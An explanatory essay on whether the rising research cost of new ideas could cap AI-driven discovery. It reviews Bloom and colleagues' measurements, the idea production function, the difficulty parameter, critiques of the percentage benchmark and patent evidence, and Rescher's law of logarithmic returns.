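# Does the Rising Cost of New Ideas Put a Ceiling on What AI Could Discover?

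## What it means for ideas to get harder to find

Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find when each further step of scientific or technical progress takes more research than the one before. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues reported this pattern everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of a computer chip, for example, came to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This pattern leaves open whether discoveries will only keep requiring more research or will eventually reach a point that even a very capable AI could not pass. A larger or better-funded research force can supply more research, and so can an AI that does research, but no amount of research can get past a true limit.

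A limit on discovery would be a reason to doubt the gravest AI risk scenarios, which involve an AI that has left human science far behind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) uses the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to argue against the view that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Harris's *Summary* of that argument adds that readers who accept it may also worry less about human extinction from AI. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a newsletter essay from late 2023, predicted that on many tasks AI would level off near human performance once it reached the frontier of human knowledge. AI Futures Project, which forecasts very fast AI progress, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some fields have a limit but sees no reason to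 put it at the human level.

### Four claims that sound alike

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing four claims, and separating them requires two definitions. Research effort is the amount of research a field or country does in a year. Economists usually measure it by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, and they call the result the number of effective researchers. A laboratory that spends $10 million in a year when a researcher's annual wage is $100,000 counts as 100 effective researchers, whether it spends the money on salaries or microscopes. Research productivity is the percentage improvement in a technology that one unit of research effort yields. The technology's growth rate is research effort multiplied by research productivity.

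The four claims are:

- Research productivity is falling. One researcher adds a smaller percentage than one researcher used to.
- Progress is slowing. All the researchers together add a smaller percentage each year than they used to.
- Progress has a speed limit, a maximum rate that more thinking alone cannot raise. If a drug trial has to follow its patients for five years, it takes five years however clever its designers are.
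- Progress has a ceiling, a level of technology that no amount of research effort can exceed.

Suppose a field designs sensors and judges its progress by the sensitivity of its best one. Every decade, the field doubles its staff and its best sensor becomes twice as sensitive.

| Decade | Researchers | Sensitivity, start to end | Improvement | Improvement per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 to 20 | 100% | 1% |
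| 2 | 200 | 20 to 40 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 40 to 80 | 100% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 80 to 160 | 100% | 0.125% |

By the fourth decade, research productivity is an eighth of what it was in the first, yet progress has not slowed. Suppose also that the field could have improved faster at any time by hiring faster, and that it can keep improving as long as its staff keeps growing. Then it has no speed limit and no ceiling, so the first claim is true and the other three are false. The table is consistent with these assumptions but does not confirm them, because its four rows would be the same if sensitivity could never exceed 200 and the field were a few years from reaching that limit.

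If the doubling continued, the field would need more than three billion researchers in its twenty-sixth decade. Long before then, it would run short of people and its progress would slow, even with plenty left to discover. In the lecture *The past and future of economic growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) calls this the "Red Queen" reading of growth, in which a country has to run faster and faster just to keep growing at 2 percent.

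In a 2017 brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Bloom and colleagues give an accounting explanation for weak productivity growth: research effort has not risen fast enough to offset falling research productivity. They compare new ideas to newer sources of oil, which keep coming but cost more to extract, and advise anyone who wants growth to recover to spend more on research. The essay *Draft for comment* says that readers outside academic economics have misunderstood the 2020 study, and argues that growth need not stagnate because ideas are harder to find. That seems right, since whether growth stagnates also depends on how much research effort the world will supply.

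Thorstad, a sceptic about AI, compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours to weeks. Thorstad argues that using AI would not change this, because the easy discoveries in a problem run out no matter who works on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that improvements to AI will become harder to find as AI learns to improve itself.

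Both arguments can hold without a ceiling on discovery. The pond comparison can suggest one, because a pond contains a last fish, but the wait between catches would lengthen in an ocean too. Both arguments require difficulty to rise faster than the research effort that AI adds, so they depend on how large each increase is. Thorstad allows that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder modest advances on present knowledge, and directs the argument at advances of many orders of magnitude.

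The case in Understanding AI is mostly about speed. The essay accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks, but argues that progress beyond what people already know takes trial and error in the physical world, as when Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay on AI as a "normal technology" the AI Futures Project quotes at length, argue similarly. Much valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, and societies will not let anyone scale those up quickly. They point to the self-driving car, which took more than two decades to develop because each round of road experience had to be safe, while AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed a few hours.

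The AI Futures Project answers that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. A learner that learns more from each hour of experience needs fewer hours, and future AI systems may learn far more per hour than present ones. This is a good reply when the delay comes from slow learning, but it is much weaker for the five-year drug trial, where researchers have to wait to see how the drug affects patients.

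One slow part of a process can also limit the speed of the whole. Speeding up nine-tenths of a computation without limit makes the whole at most ten times faster if the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad uses this arithmetic to argue for bottlenecks in AI progress, and treats them separately from falling research productivity. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such parts "weak links". A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but the owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute and which hypothesis to test. Jones expects weak links to delay the large gains from AI until machines take over the vast majority of them, but a delay does not by itself determine how far progress eventually goes.

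### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an equation that they call the idea production function. In words, the amount by which a technology improves in a year depends on how much research people do that year and on how far the technology has already come. In symbols:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which the technology level rises, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The other symbols are:

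- S, research effort, in effective researchers.
- A, the technology level: the measured quantity that research improves, such as chip density, crop yield or an economy's productivity.
- λ, the duplication parameter: how much of a simultaneous increase in effort becomes extra progress. At λ = 1/2, four times as many researchers make only twice the progress, because they partly repeat each other's work.
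- β, the difficulty parameter: how fast research productivity falls as A rises. Above zero, ideas are getting harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ S^λ A^(−β), the form Jones (2021) uses in the paper version of the lecture. The last factor, A^(−β), represents how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given effort yields.

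Whether ideas are getting harder to find can depend on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute units. A rise from 1 to 2 is the same percentage growth as a rise from 2 to 4, but half as large in absolute terms. In the sensor field, each researcher adds 0.1 units of sensitivity per decade, in the fourth decade as in the first. Ideas there have therefore become eight times harder to find when progress is measured in percentages, but no harder when it is measured in units. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the Bloom study, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

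Part of the answer is a matter of definition, since much of this literature uses "idea" to mean a proportional improvement in productivity. The rest depends on β. With λ set to 1 for simplicity, a β below 1 means that each researcher adds more in absolute terms as the technology advances, even while the percentage gain shrinks. If β is above 1, the absolute contribution shrinks too. Jones puts β at roughly 0.2 for computer chips and roughly 3 for the US economy, so the objection is strong for chips but very weak for the economy as a whole.

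A whole economy has no equivalent of transistors per chip, so A usually stands for total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a country has the same workers and machines as last year and produces 1 percent more, its total factor productivity has risen by 1 percent. The measure is broad because it also rises when an economy puts its workers and capital to better use, which Jones counts among the causes of past American growth. In the lecture, Jones concedes that the accurate description of a positive β is that productivity growth gets harder to achieve.

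Research productivity can fall because the easy discoveries have gone, which β captures, or because more people are chasing the same discoveries at the same time, which λ captures. The sensor table fits β = 1 with λ = 1 and β = 1/2 with λ = 1/2 equally well, so we can't tell from falling output per researcher alone how much of the fall is due to difficulty and how much to crowding.

Two families of growth theory differ in the size of β. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero, so research productivity stays constant and a larger research force means permanently faster growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explains that with a growing population, growth in this model keeps accelerating. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts the model's predictions, and modified the model so that β is above zero. In models of this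 second kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, steady percentage growth needs steadily growing research effort.

Neither model contains a ceiling. As long as someone is doing research, the right-hand side of the equation stays above zero at every level of A, however large β is. The equation also puts no limit on the speed of progress, because more research effort always makes progress faster. An economist who fits it to data has therefore assumed that neither limit exists, so a good fit is not evidence against either one.

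### The order of the questions

Judging whether rising costs put a ceiling on what AI could discover requires answering several questions, most of which depend on the answer to an earlier one.

1. Measure how far research productivity has fallen, in single technologies and in whole economies.
2. Work out what those measurements imply for progress over time, both when research effort keeps growing and when it stops.
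3. Ask whether the historical record could reveal a ceiling even if there were one. The sensor table could not.
4. Look for limits in physics and in the subject under study, which may show a ceiling that the record hides.
5. Estimate how far and how fast a much larger research effort would go, allowing for experiments that thinking cannot hurry.
6. Decide whether AI research could pay its own rising cost, with each improvement in AI supplying enough new research effort to find the next.
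7. Ask whether results about human researchers carry over to AI at all. The measurements come from people, and an AI might make discoveries that people could not make at any price, or miss some that people find easily.

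## Measuring how much harder ideas have become

Bloom and colleagues used the same procedure for nearly every case they studied. They chose a quantity that research improves, divided its percentage growth by the number of effective researchers, and tracked that ratio over the decades. A flat ratio would mean that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a steady percentage indefinitely. The procedure tests whether this is true, as most recent growth models assumed.

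Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by a wage to account for rising pay. Wages rise as a country gets richer, so a laboratory with the same staff costs more each decade. Dividing growth by dollars would make research productivity appear to fall even where ideas had become no harder to find. For the wage, they used the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Less able researchers usually earn less, so hiring them adds less to the resulting count of researchers.

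They also set the duplication parameter λ to 1, so any crowding among researchers is counted as ideas becoming harder to find. They argue that duplication should matter less when a workforce grows over decades than when it doubles in a year, and that economists have not agreed on any other value for λ. They add that research productivity would still have fallen even if research effort had grown half as fast.

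### From the whole economy to single firms

For the US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research output by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade, and research input by national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. From the 1930s to the 2000s, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold, while research productivity, the growth produced per researcher, fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in the number of researchers, since research productivity would have fallen 23-fold even if growth had held steady. Slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. At this pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

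Since the late 1990s, economists have argued that figures like these can fall simply because researchers are spread across more products. Suppose an economy has 100 researchers improving 10 products, and later has 1,000 researchers improving 100 products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before, but the economy-wide ratio of growth to researchers has fallen tenfold. Bloom and colleagues tested this argument by studying single technologies, where growth in the number of products could not distort the results.

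Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which they treat as steady growth of 35 percent a year. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and found that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. With growth assumed steady, research productivity fell 18-fold. The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research. The narrowest industry-wide count gives an 8-fold fall and the broadest a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but that figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

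Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. The study measures research effort for each of four crops in two ways, one covering only seed breeding and genetic modification and the other adding crop protection such as pesticides. For corn, effort on seeds rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and research productivity fell 52-fold. With crop protection included, effort rose about 5-fold and research productivity fell 12-fold.

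Medicine is harder to measure. The US Food and Drug Administration's annual approvals of new drugs showed little trend from 1970, while research effort rose 9-fold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but approvals then picked up, leaving a 5-fold fall by 2014. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and input by the number of scientific publications on each disease. In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people; by 2006, the figure was just over one. But the ratio had been rising before the mid-1980s, so for about a decade progress against cancer was getting easier. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, since scientists may have begun to publish more papers for the same amount of work.

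The last set of data covers American companies listed on the stock market. Among 469 firms followed across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold, and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold. Productivity rose at about 12 percent of these firms. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but counting those decades as 1 percent growth still gives a 7.9-fold fall. Sales can change for many reasons besides new ideas, so this evidence is weaker than the chip and crop data, although it covers far more of the economy. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) extended the finding beyond the United States.

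### Reading off the difficulty parameter

To get β from these data, start with the idea production function. With λ at 1, research productivity equals δA^(−β), so each 1 percent rise in A lowers research productivity by about β percent. Therefore:

β = yearly percentage fall in research productivity ÷ yearly percentage growth of A

The ratio is about 0.2 for chips (6.8 divided by 35) and more than 3 for the economy (about 5 divided by 1.5). The 2017 working paper puts the figure for the economy at 3.4.

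| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seeds only | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.8 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
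| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.7 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 10.6-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | none (a 1.7-fold rise) | −0.9 |
| Listed firms, sales | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have the smallest positive β in the table, because chips improved so much. Each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only about 13 percent, but the industry went through more than twenty doublings in 43 years. Total factor productivity takes about 46 years to double at 1.5 percent a year, and with β at 3.4, a single doubling lowers research productivity by about 90 percent.

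Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research despite falling returns because demand for better chips was so strong. By their own figures, research on corn and soybean seeds grew nearly 8 percent a year and chip research just under 7, although they write that chip research grew faster than research anywhere else in the economy.

Some of these estimates are sensitive to what counts as research effort. For cotton, β is 2.5 without pesticide research and −0.9 with it, using the same yields. The negative value would mean that ideas for raising cotton yields were getting easier to find. The broader count seems better here, because the study measures what farmers harvest, and insects reduce the harvest. Every other crop has a β well above zero on either count.

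This problem is especially serious for slow-growing technologies. Cotton yields grew by about 1.4 percent a year, so an error of one percentage point in the growth of research effort changes β by about 0.7. The same error changes the estimate for the whole economy by almost as much, but changes the estimate for chips by only 0.03. Even the misleading count that includes only Intel would give a β of about 0.4 for chips.

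The figures also depend on the assumption about duplication. If λ were 1/2, β would be about 0.1 for chips and about 2 for the economy. Ideas would still be getting harder to find in both, but duplication would explain much of the fall in research productivity.

A sceptic about AI could therefore quote 3.4 and an optimist 0.2 from the same study. Each would need a reason to think that the research an AI would do resembles the field their figure comes from more than the other field.

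### Percentages or absolute amounts

Bloom and colleagues call their percentage definition of an idea convenient and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In the Equitable Growth comment that questioned this benchmark, the economist Brad DeLong accepted that progress is getting harder when measured in percentages. He added that innovations do less for people's well-being as people get richer, and that this should surprise nobody.

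The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, recalculated the chip figures on the assumption that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. By 2014, the yearly increase in transistors per chip was 1,155,546 times as large as in 1971, and the industry had 18 times as many researchers. By this measure, research productivity rose 64,197-fold, whereas the benchmark based on percentage growth in transistors per chip gives an 18-fold fall.

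An idea could plausibly improve chips by a percentage or by a fixed amount. A new design that needs 10 percent fewer components for each transistor improves any chip by about the same percentage, while a thinner material along one side of a transistor may add a fixed amount. A graph of transistor counts cannot show which kind of idea engineers were finding, because a steady flow of percentage improvements and a rapidly growing flow of fixed ones can produce the same curve.

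Both results describe the same history and follow from a single β. Percentage growth per researcher is proportional to A^(−β), and absolute growth per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β). With a β of 0.207, a 1,155,546-fold rise in A cuts percentage growth per researcher by a factor of 18 and raises absolute growth per researcher by a factor of about 64,000.

For the economy as a whole, measuring growth in absolute amounts instead of percentages reduces the measured decline much less. Total factor productivity grew 1.5 percent a year and roughly tripled over the period, so a 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher is still about a 14-fold fall in absolute growth per researcher.

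The growth in research effort also limits how much additive growth could explain. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. If the number of researchers had stayed the same, this pattern would mean that nothing had become harder in absolute terms, and β would be 1. But American research effort rose 23-fold, so each equal increase in productivity took more and more researchers.

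Whether ideas for raising corn yields have become harder to find also depends on what happened to research effort. According to a chapter in an OECD book, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year as yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre. If progress is measured in bushels instead of percentages, these figures show that ideas did not get harder to find. But Bloom and colleagues, who count research on corn alone over a longer period, find that effort rose at least fivefold, so by their count each extra bushel did take more research.

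Guzey and colleagues also object that the study changes its benchmark from case to case. It measures chips and crops in percentages but medicine in years of life saved. The stated reason is that life expectancy has risen in a straight line, but crop yields have too. Guzey and colleagues calculate that a percentage benchmark for medicine would give a 1.9-fold fall in research productivity, while a logarithmic one, on which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, would give a 1.2-fold rise.

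They conclude that choosing a benchmark to match the historical trend makes the result depend entirely on the number of researchers. This is a fair criticism of the chip estimate, which takes steady growth as given, but a less fair one of the estimate for the whole economy, which uses each decade's actual growth. Still, whatever the benchmark, if a field progresses at a steady pace with 18 times as many researchers, keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as much research effort.

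Even when people agree to use percentages, β depends on what they measure. Suppose an engineer counts the transistors along one edge of a square chip instead of on its whole surface. The edge count is the square root of the total (100 for a chip with 10,000 transistors), so when density grows by 35 percent a year, the edge count grows by about 17.5 percent. Research productivity still falls by 6.8 percent a year, but β is now 6.8 divided by 17.5, or about 0.4. In general, replacing A with A^k divides β by k. Changing from bushels to tonnes has no effect on β, because it multiplies every value by the same number.

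This is a serious problem for applying a β from the table to AI, because machine intelligence has no agreed unit, and two reasonable scales could give very different values of β for the same history. The comparison between 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy has a similar weakness, since doubling transistor density is very different from doubling an economy's productivity.

The right benchmark depends on the claim about AI. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI would improve itself by orders of magnitude, which is a claim about multiplication, so percentages are a fair test of it. Finding new medicines at a useful rate does not require percentage growth, so absolute amounts are the fairer test of whether AI could keep doing that.

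### Counting ideas separately from growth

Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, argues that Bloom and colleagues mainly measured whether science is slowing down, meaning that a given amount of spending or labour yields less. One explanation for the slowdown is that ideas are getting harder to find, and another is that the institutions that fund and carry out research have become worse at it. US output per person grew by about 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, about 2 percent from 1974 to 1999 and about 1.4 percent since 2000, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Some step between research funding and economic growth has become less effective, but these figures do not show which one. The cause matters for AI because an AI would inherit any difficulty in the subject itself but might avoid one in how universities award grants.

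In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the problem by separately measuring how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth an idea produces. They counted patents as ideas and matched them to confidential census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. In their data, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same overall pattern that Bloom and colleagues reported.

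They then ran four tests, each based on a different meaning of "harder to find":

- Patents per dollar of research, after adjusting for inflation, rose across all firms. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, which is the group that many earlier studies relied on. Patents that later inventors cite often, and "breakthrough" patents, rose even among listed firms.
- Patents became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it could expect about 4.8 percent more.
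- After allowing for changes in research effort, average patenting per firm showed a clear long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.
- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over time.

Growth that patents and employment do not explain was lower in the later years, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

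In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, Tadepalli used an earlier draft of this work to argue that markets are the bottleneck. If seed companies kept inventing better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, crop yields would stop rising, and an economist who measured ideas by yields would conclude that ideas had run out. Tadepalli reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled since 1977, while the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. Tadepalli also cites research showing that productive firms have been losing market share to less productive ones.

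This explanation works for the crop figures in the Bloom study, which are yields on working farms and so depend on what farmers choose to plant. It is much weaker for chips, because poor competition between firms does not obviously change how many researchers it takes to double the number of transistors on a chip.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the 41-fold fall happened earlier, before the patent data begin, so a recent decline in competition cannot explain it.

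Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and patents differ greatly in value. Fort and colleagues therefore count citations and breakthroughs, which they define as patents worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones. But the kind of invention that firms patent has changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, while the share from information, management and professional services rose to 66 percent. Rising patents per dollar could partly reflect a shift towards work that is cheaper to patent. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find.

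Even if patents are a good count of ideas, the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Patents per researcher are an absolute measure, like transistors per researcher, and can rise whenever β is below 1. The finding is therefore hard to reconcile with an economy-wide β of 3.4, but compatible with the 0.2 for chips. The link to sales is also between growth rates, since a firm's productivity rises with the percentage growth of its patent stock. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones for 10 percent growth, and a firm with 1,000 needs 100. Steady growth would require more and more new patents, even if each patent required no more research than before.

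The patent evidence weakens the claim that each new invention must take more research than the last. It also gives some support to the view that AI's economic effects will be slow. If markets are the bottleneck, AI could greatly reduce the research needed for each invention without raising productivity growth nearly as much, because firms would still have to adopt the inventions and take customers from less productive rivals.

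## Working out what a rising cost implies

If research productivity falls as a technology advances, future progress depends on how much research people go on doing. In its percentage form, the idea production function gives a technology's growth rate g as:

g = δ S^λ A^(−β)

Growth speeds up when research effort S rises and slows down when the technology level A rises. Long-run growth therefore depends on whether research effort keeps growing or levels off.

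### When research effort keeps growing

Suppose research effort grows by n percent a year. This raises the growth rate of the technology by λn percent a year. But the technology itself is growing by g percent a year, which makes ideas harder to find and lowers the growth rate by βg percent a year. The two effects cancel when βg equals λn, so the steady growth rate is:

g = λn / β

A technology's growth rate moves towards this rate over time. Growth slows if it is above this rate, because difficulty rises faster than effort can offset, and picks up if it is below, because effort outpaces difficulty.

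With λ at 1 and research effort growing 3 percent a year, a technology with a β of 3 improves by 1 percent a year, and one with a β of 0.2 improves by 15 percent a year. Both rates can continue for as long as research effort keeps growing.

A one-time expansion of research raises growth only temporarily. Suppose a country doubles its research effort, which raises growth from 1 percent a year to 2, and then lets effort grow at the old rate. Jones calculates that half of the extra growth disappears within 14 years if β is 3, but that this takes 203 years if β is 0.2. The level of technology remains permanently higher than it would have been, eventually 26 percent higher in the first case and 32 times as high in the second.

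The steady growth rate depends only on the ratio of λ to β. This helps because the historical data cannot separate crowding among researchers from growing difficulty. Halving λ lowers the fitted β by half for chips and by about 40 percent for the economy, so the forecast changes little.

### When research effort stays the same

Now suppose research effort S is constant. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function, dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β), by A^(β−1) gives:

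A^(β−1) dA/dt = δ S^λ

The right-hand side is now a constant, and the left-hand side is the yearly increase in A^β/β. So A^β rises by the same amount every year. If A₀ is the starting level, g₀ the starting growth rate and t the number of years, then:

A = A₀ (1 + β g₀ t)^(1/β)

g = g₀ / (1 + β g₀ t)

The bracket in the first equation grows without limit, so A eventually passes any given level. A therefore has no ceiling here, as was also true when effort was growing. A's percentage growth rate falls towards zero but never reaches it.

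If β is 1, A rises in a straight line. American corn yields rose this way between 1980 and 2008, while the country's agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Yields were growing by 1.5 percent a year at the start, and with a β of 1 the formula gives growth of about 1.06 percent after 28 years, close to the actual 1.0 percent. The estimate of β for corn is 4.5 when crop protection counts as research. With that β, growth would have fallen to about 0.5 percent if research on corn had also stayed constant. The OECD book that contains the corn figures also reports that broader measures of American agricultural progress slowed, and changes in climate or pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

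The equation also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before, because doubling A multiplies A^β by 2^β, and A^β rises at a constant speed. That is 8 times as long if β is 3 and 1.15 times if β is 0.2. The table assumes constant research effort and initial growth of 1 percent a year for the economy's productivity and 35 percent a year for chips.

| Doubling | Economy (β = 3) | Chips (β = 0.2) |
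|---|---|---|
| 1st | 230 years | 2.1 years |
| 2nd | 1,900 years | 2.4 years |
| 3rd | 15,000 years | 2.8 years |
| 4th | 120,000 years | 3.2 years |
| 10th | 31 billion years | 7.4 years |

For the economy, this is close to what the sceptics predict. Productivity would have no ceiling, but nobody alive today would see it double. For chips, constant effort would have been a much smaller problem. Ten doublings would have taken about 43 years, compared with about 20 if growth had stayed at 35 percent.

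These figures are based on the assumption that researchers do not duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1/2, Bloom and colleagues' figures for the economy imply a β of about 2 instead of 3.4, so with constant effort each doubling would take about 4 times as long as the last, instead of about 11 times. Progress slows less in this case because duplication does not get worse when the number of researchers stays the same.

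They also assume that knowledge never loses its value. A wheat variety bred to resist a fungus becomes less useful when the fungus adapts, and breeders must then do new research just to maintain yields. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of obsolescence to a growth model. In the model, productivity growth falls to zero as population growth falls to zero. With a constant number of researchers, technology can settle at a level where each year's discoveries only replace that year's losses. More researchers would raise that level, so it is not a ceiling. Innovation can also alternate between fast and slow periods if existing knowledge makes new ideas hard enough to find, but the paper presents the parameter values behind its most complex examples as a stress test, not as estimates for a real economy.

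### A thousand times the effort

If λ is 1, ten people working for 100 years achieve as much as 100 people working for 10 years. Only cumulative effort matters, meaning the total researcher-years a field has received. For a field that started from a very low level, A^β is roughly proportional to cumulative effort, so multiplying that effort by 1,000 multiplies A by about 1,000^(1/β).

A thousandfold increase in cumulative effort makes the technology about 10 times better if β is 3, and 10^15 (a million billion) times better if β is 0.2.

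The second figure cannot be right for chips. A chip with 5 billion transistors would end up with 5 × 10^24. A piece of silicon one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick has about 2.5 × 10^21 atoms, so each atom would have to hold 2,000 transistors. The formula must therefore stop holding before cumulative effort has risen a thousandfold.

The data behind the β of 0.2 cannot show where improvements in chip density will stop. They cover a little more than 20 doublings, and an improvement of 10^15 would take another 50. The record up to 2014 could have been the same whether progress was going to stop after 5 more doublings or after 40. The β of 0.2 describes how costs rose over the range that engineers had already covered, so using it to predict what a vast AI research effort could achieve assumes that the same pattern continues far beyond that range.

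The β of 3 is no better tested at such distances, but it implies only a tenfold improvement, which is not obviously absurd.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a similar forecast in *Scientific Progress* (1978), four decades before the study by Bloom and colleagues. Rescher began with the physicist Max Planck's observation that every advance in science makes the next one harder, and called this Planck's principle of increasing effort.

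Rescher combined this principle with two historical trends. According to the review article *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), Rescher held that science had grown exponentially as a productive enterprise while scientific knowledge had advanced at a constant pace. Suppose a field's cumulative effort grows tenfold every 50 years, and the field makes 20 first-rate discoveries in each of those periods. Every tenfold increase in effort has then yielded another 20 discoveries. If F is the number of first-rate discoveries, E is cumulative effort and k is a constant, then:

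F = k log E

Rescher called this the law of logarithmic returns, and used it to predict what would happen in a "zero-growth world", where science could no longer expand its resources. Suppose the field in the example has accumulated as much research as its present staff would do in 50 years, and then stops growing. Its next 20 discoveries require ten times as much cumulative effort, which takes another 450 years, and the 20 after that take 4,500 years. Rescher called this slowdown "logarithmic retardation". The review describes science as approaching zero growth asymptotically, which refers to the pace of discovery. The number of discoveries keeps rising and has no maximum, so science doesn't approach a final state of knowledge.

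Rescher's law is the constant-effort solution of the idea production function in different units. Growth theorists sometimes picture technology as a ladder on which every step raises productivity by the same percentage. If each step multiplies A by q, then N steps multiply it by q^N, so N is proportional to the logarithm of A. The idea production function makes A proportional to E^(1/β), where E is cumulative effort, so log A is (1/β) log E plus a constant. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the logarithm of cumulative effort, which is Rescher's law if each first-rate discovery is one step.

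The translation also shows that Rescher's law leaves out how much each discovery improves the technology. Each step multiplies the required cumulative effort by q^β. If a discovery improves a technology by 10 percent, the next one requires a 33 percent increase in cumulative effort when β is 3, but only a 2 percent increase when β is 0.2. Someone who only counts discoveries cannot tell these cases apart.

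Rescher later stated the law in terms of information instead of effort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)* explains that, in this version, knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information produces only linear growth in knowledge. A field with 1,000 units of information would therefore need a million units to double its knowledge. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews writes that doubling knowledge would require four times the information, but that would be true of a square-root law, not a logarithmic one.

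The same reviewer objects that Rescher uses several different ideas of knowledge, including systematic understanding and high-quality information, and that the proposed laws may depend on which one is used. This objection is serious because the same history can look logarithmic if historians count breakthroughs and linear if they count published results.

### Testing the law, and two explanations for it

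Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on publication records from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The number of first-rate contributors rose much more slowly than the total number of people in the field, as Rescher predicted. The higher the standard of quality, the slower the rise. The early phases of both disciplines fitted a square-root law better. Under that law, four times the effort gives twice the result, a much better return than a large field gets under the logarithmic law.

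Returns fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science moves in cycles. In mathematics, the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms per person held steady or rose, while first-rate contributors became rarer. American patents show a similar divergence between the number of ideas and the growth that follows from them.

However, a count of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, because reputation is partly relative. If a field becomes ten times larger and everyone in it works as well as before, historians may still not remember ten times as many people. Some of the logarithmic pattern could come from limits on how many names people can remember.

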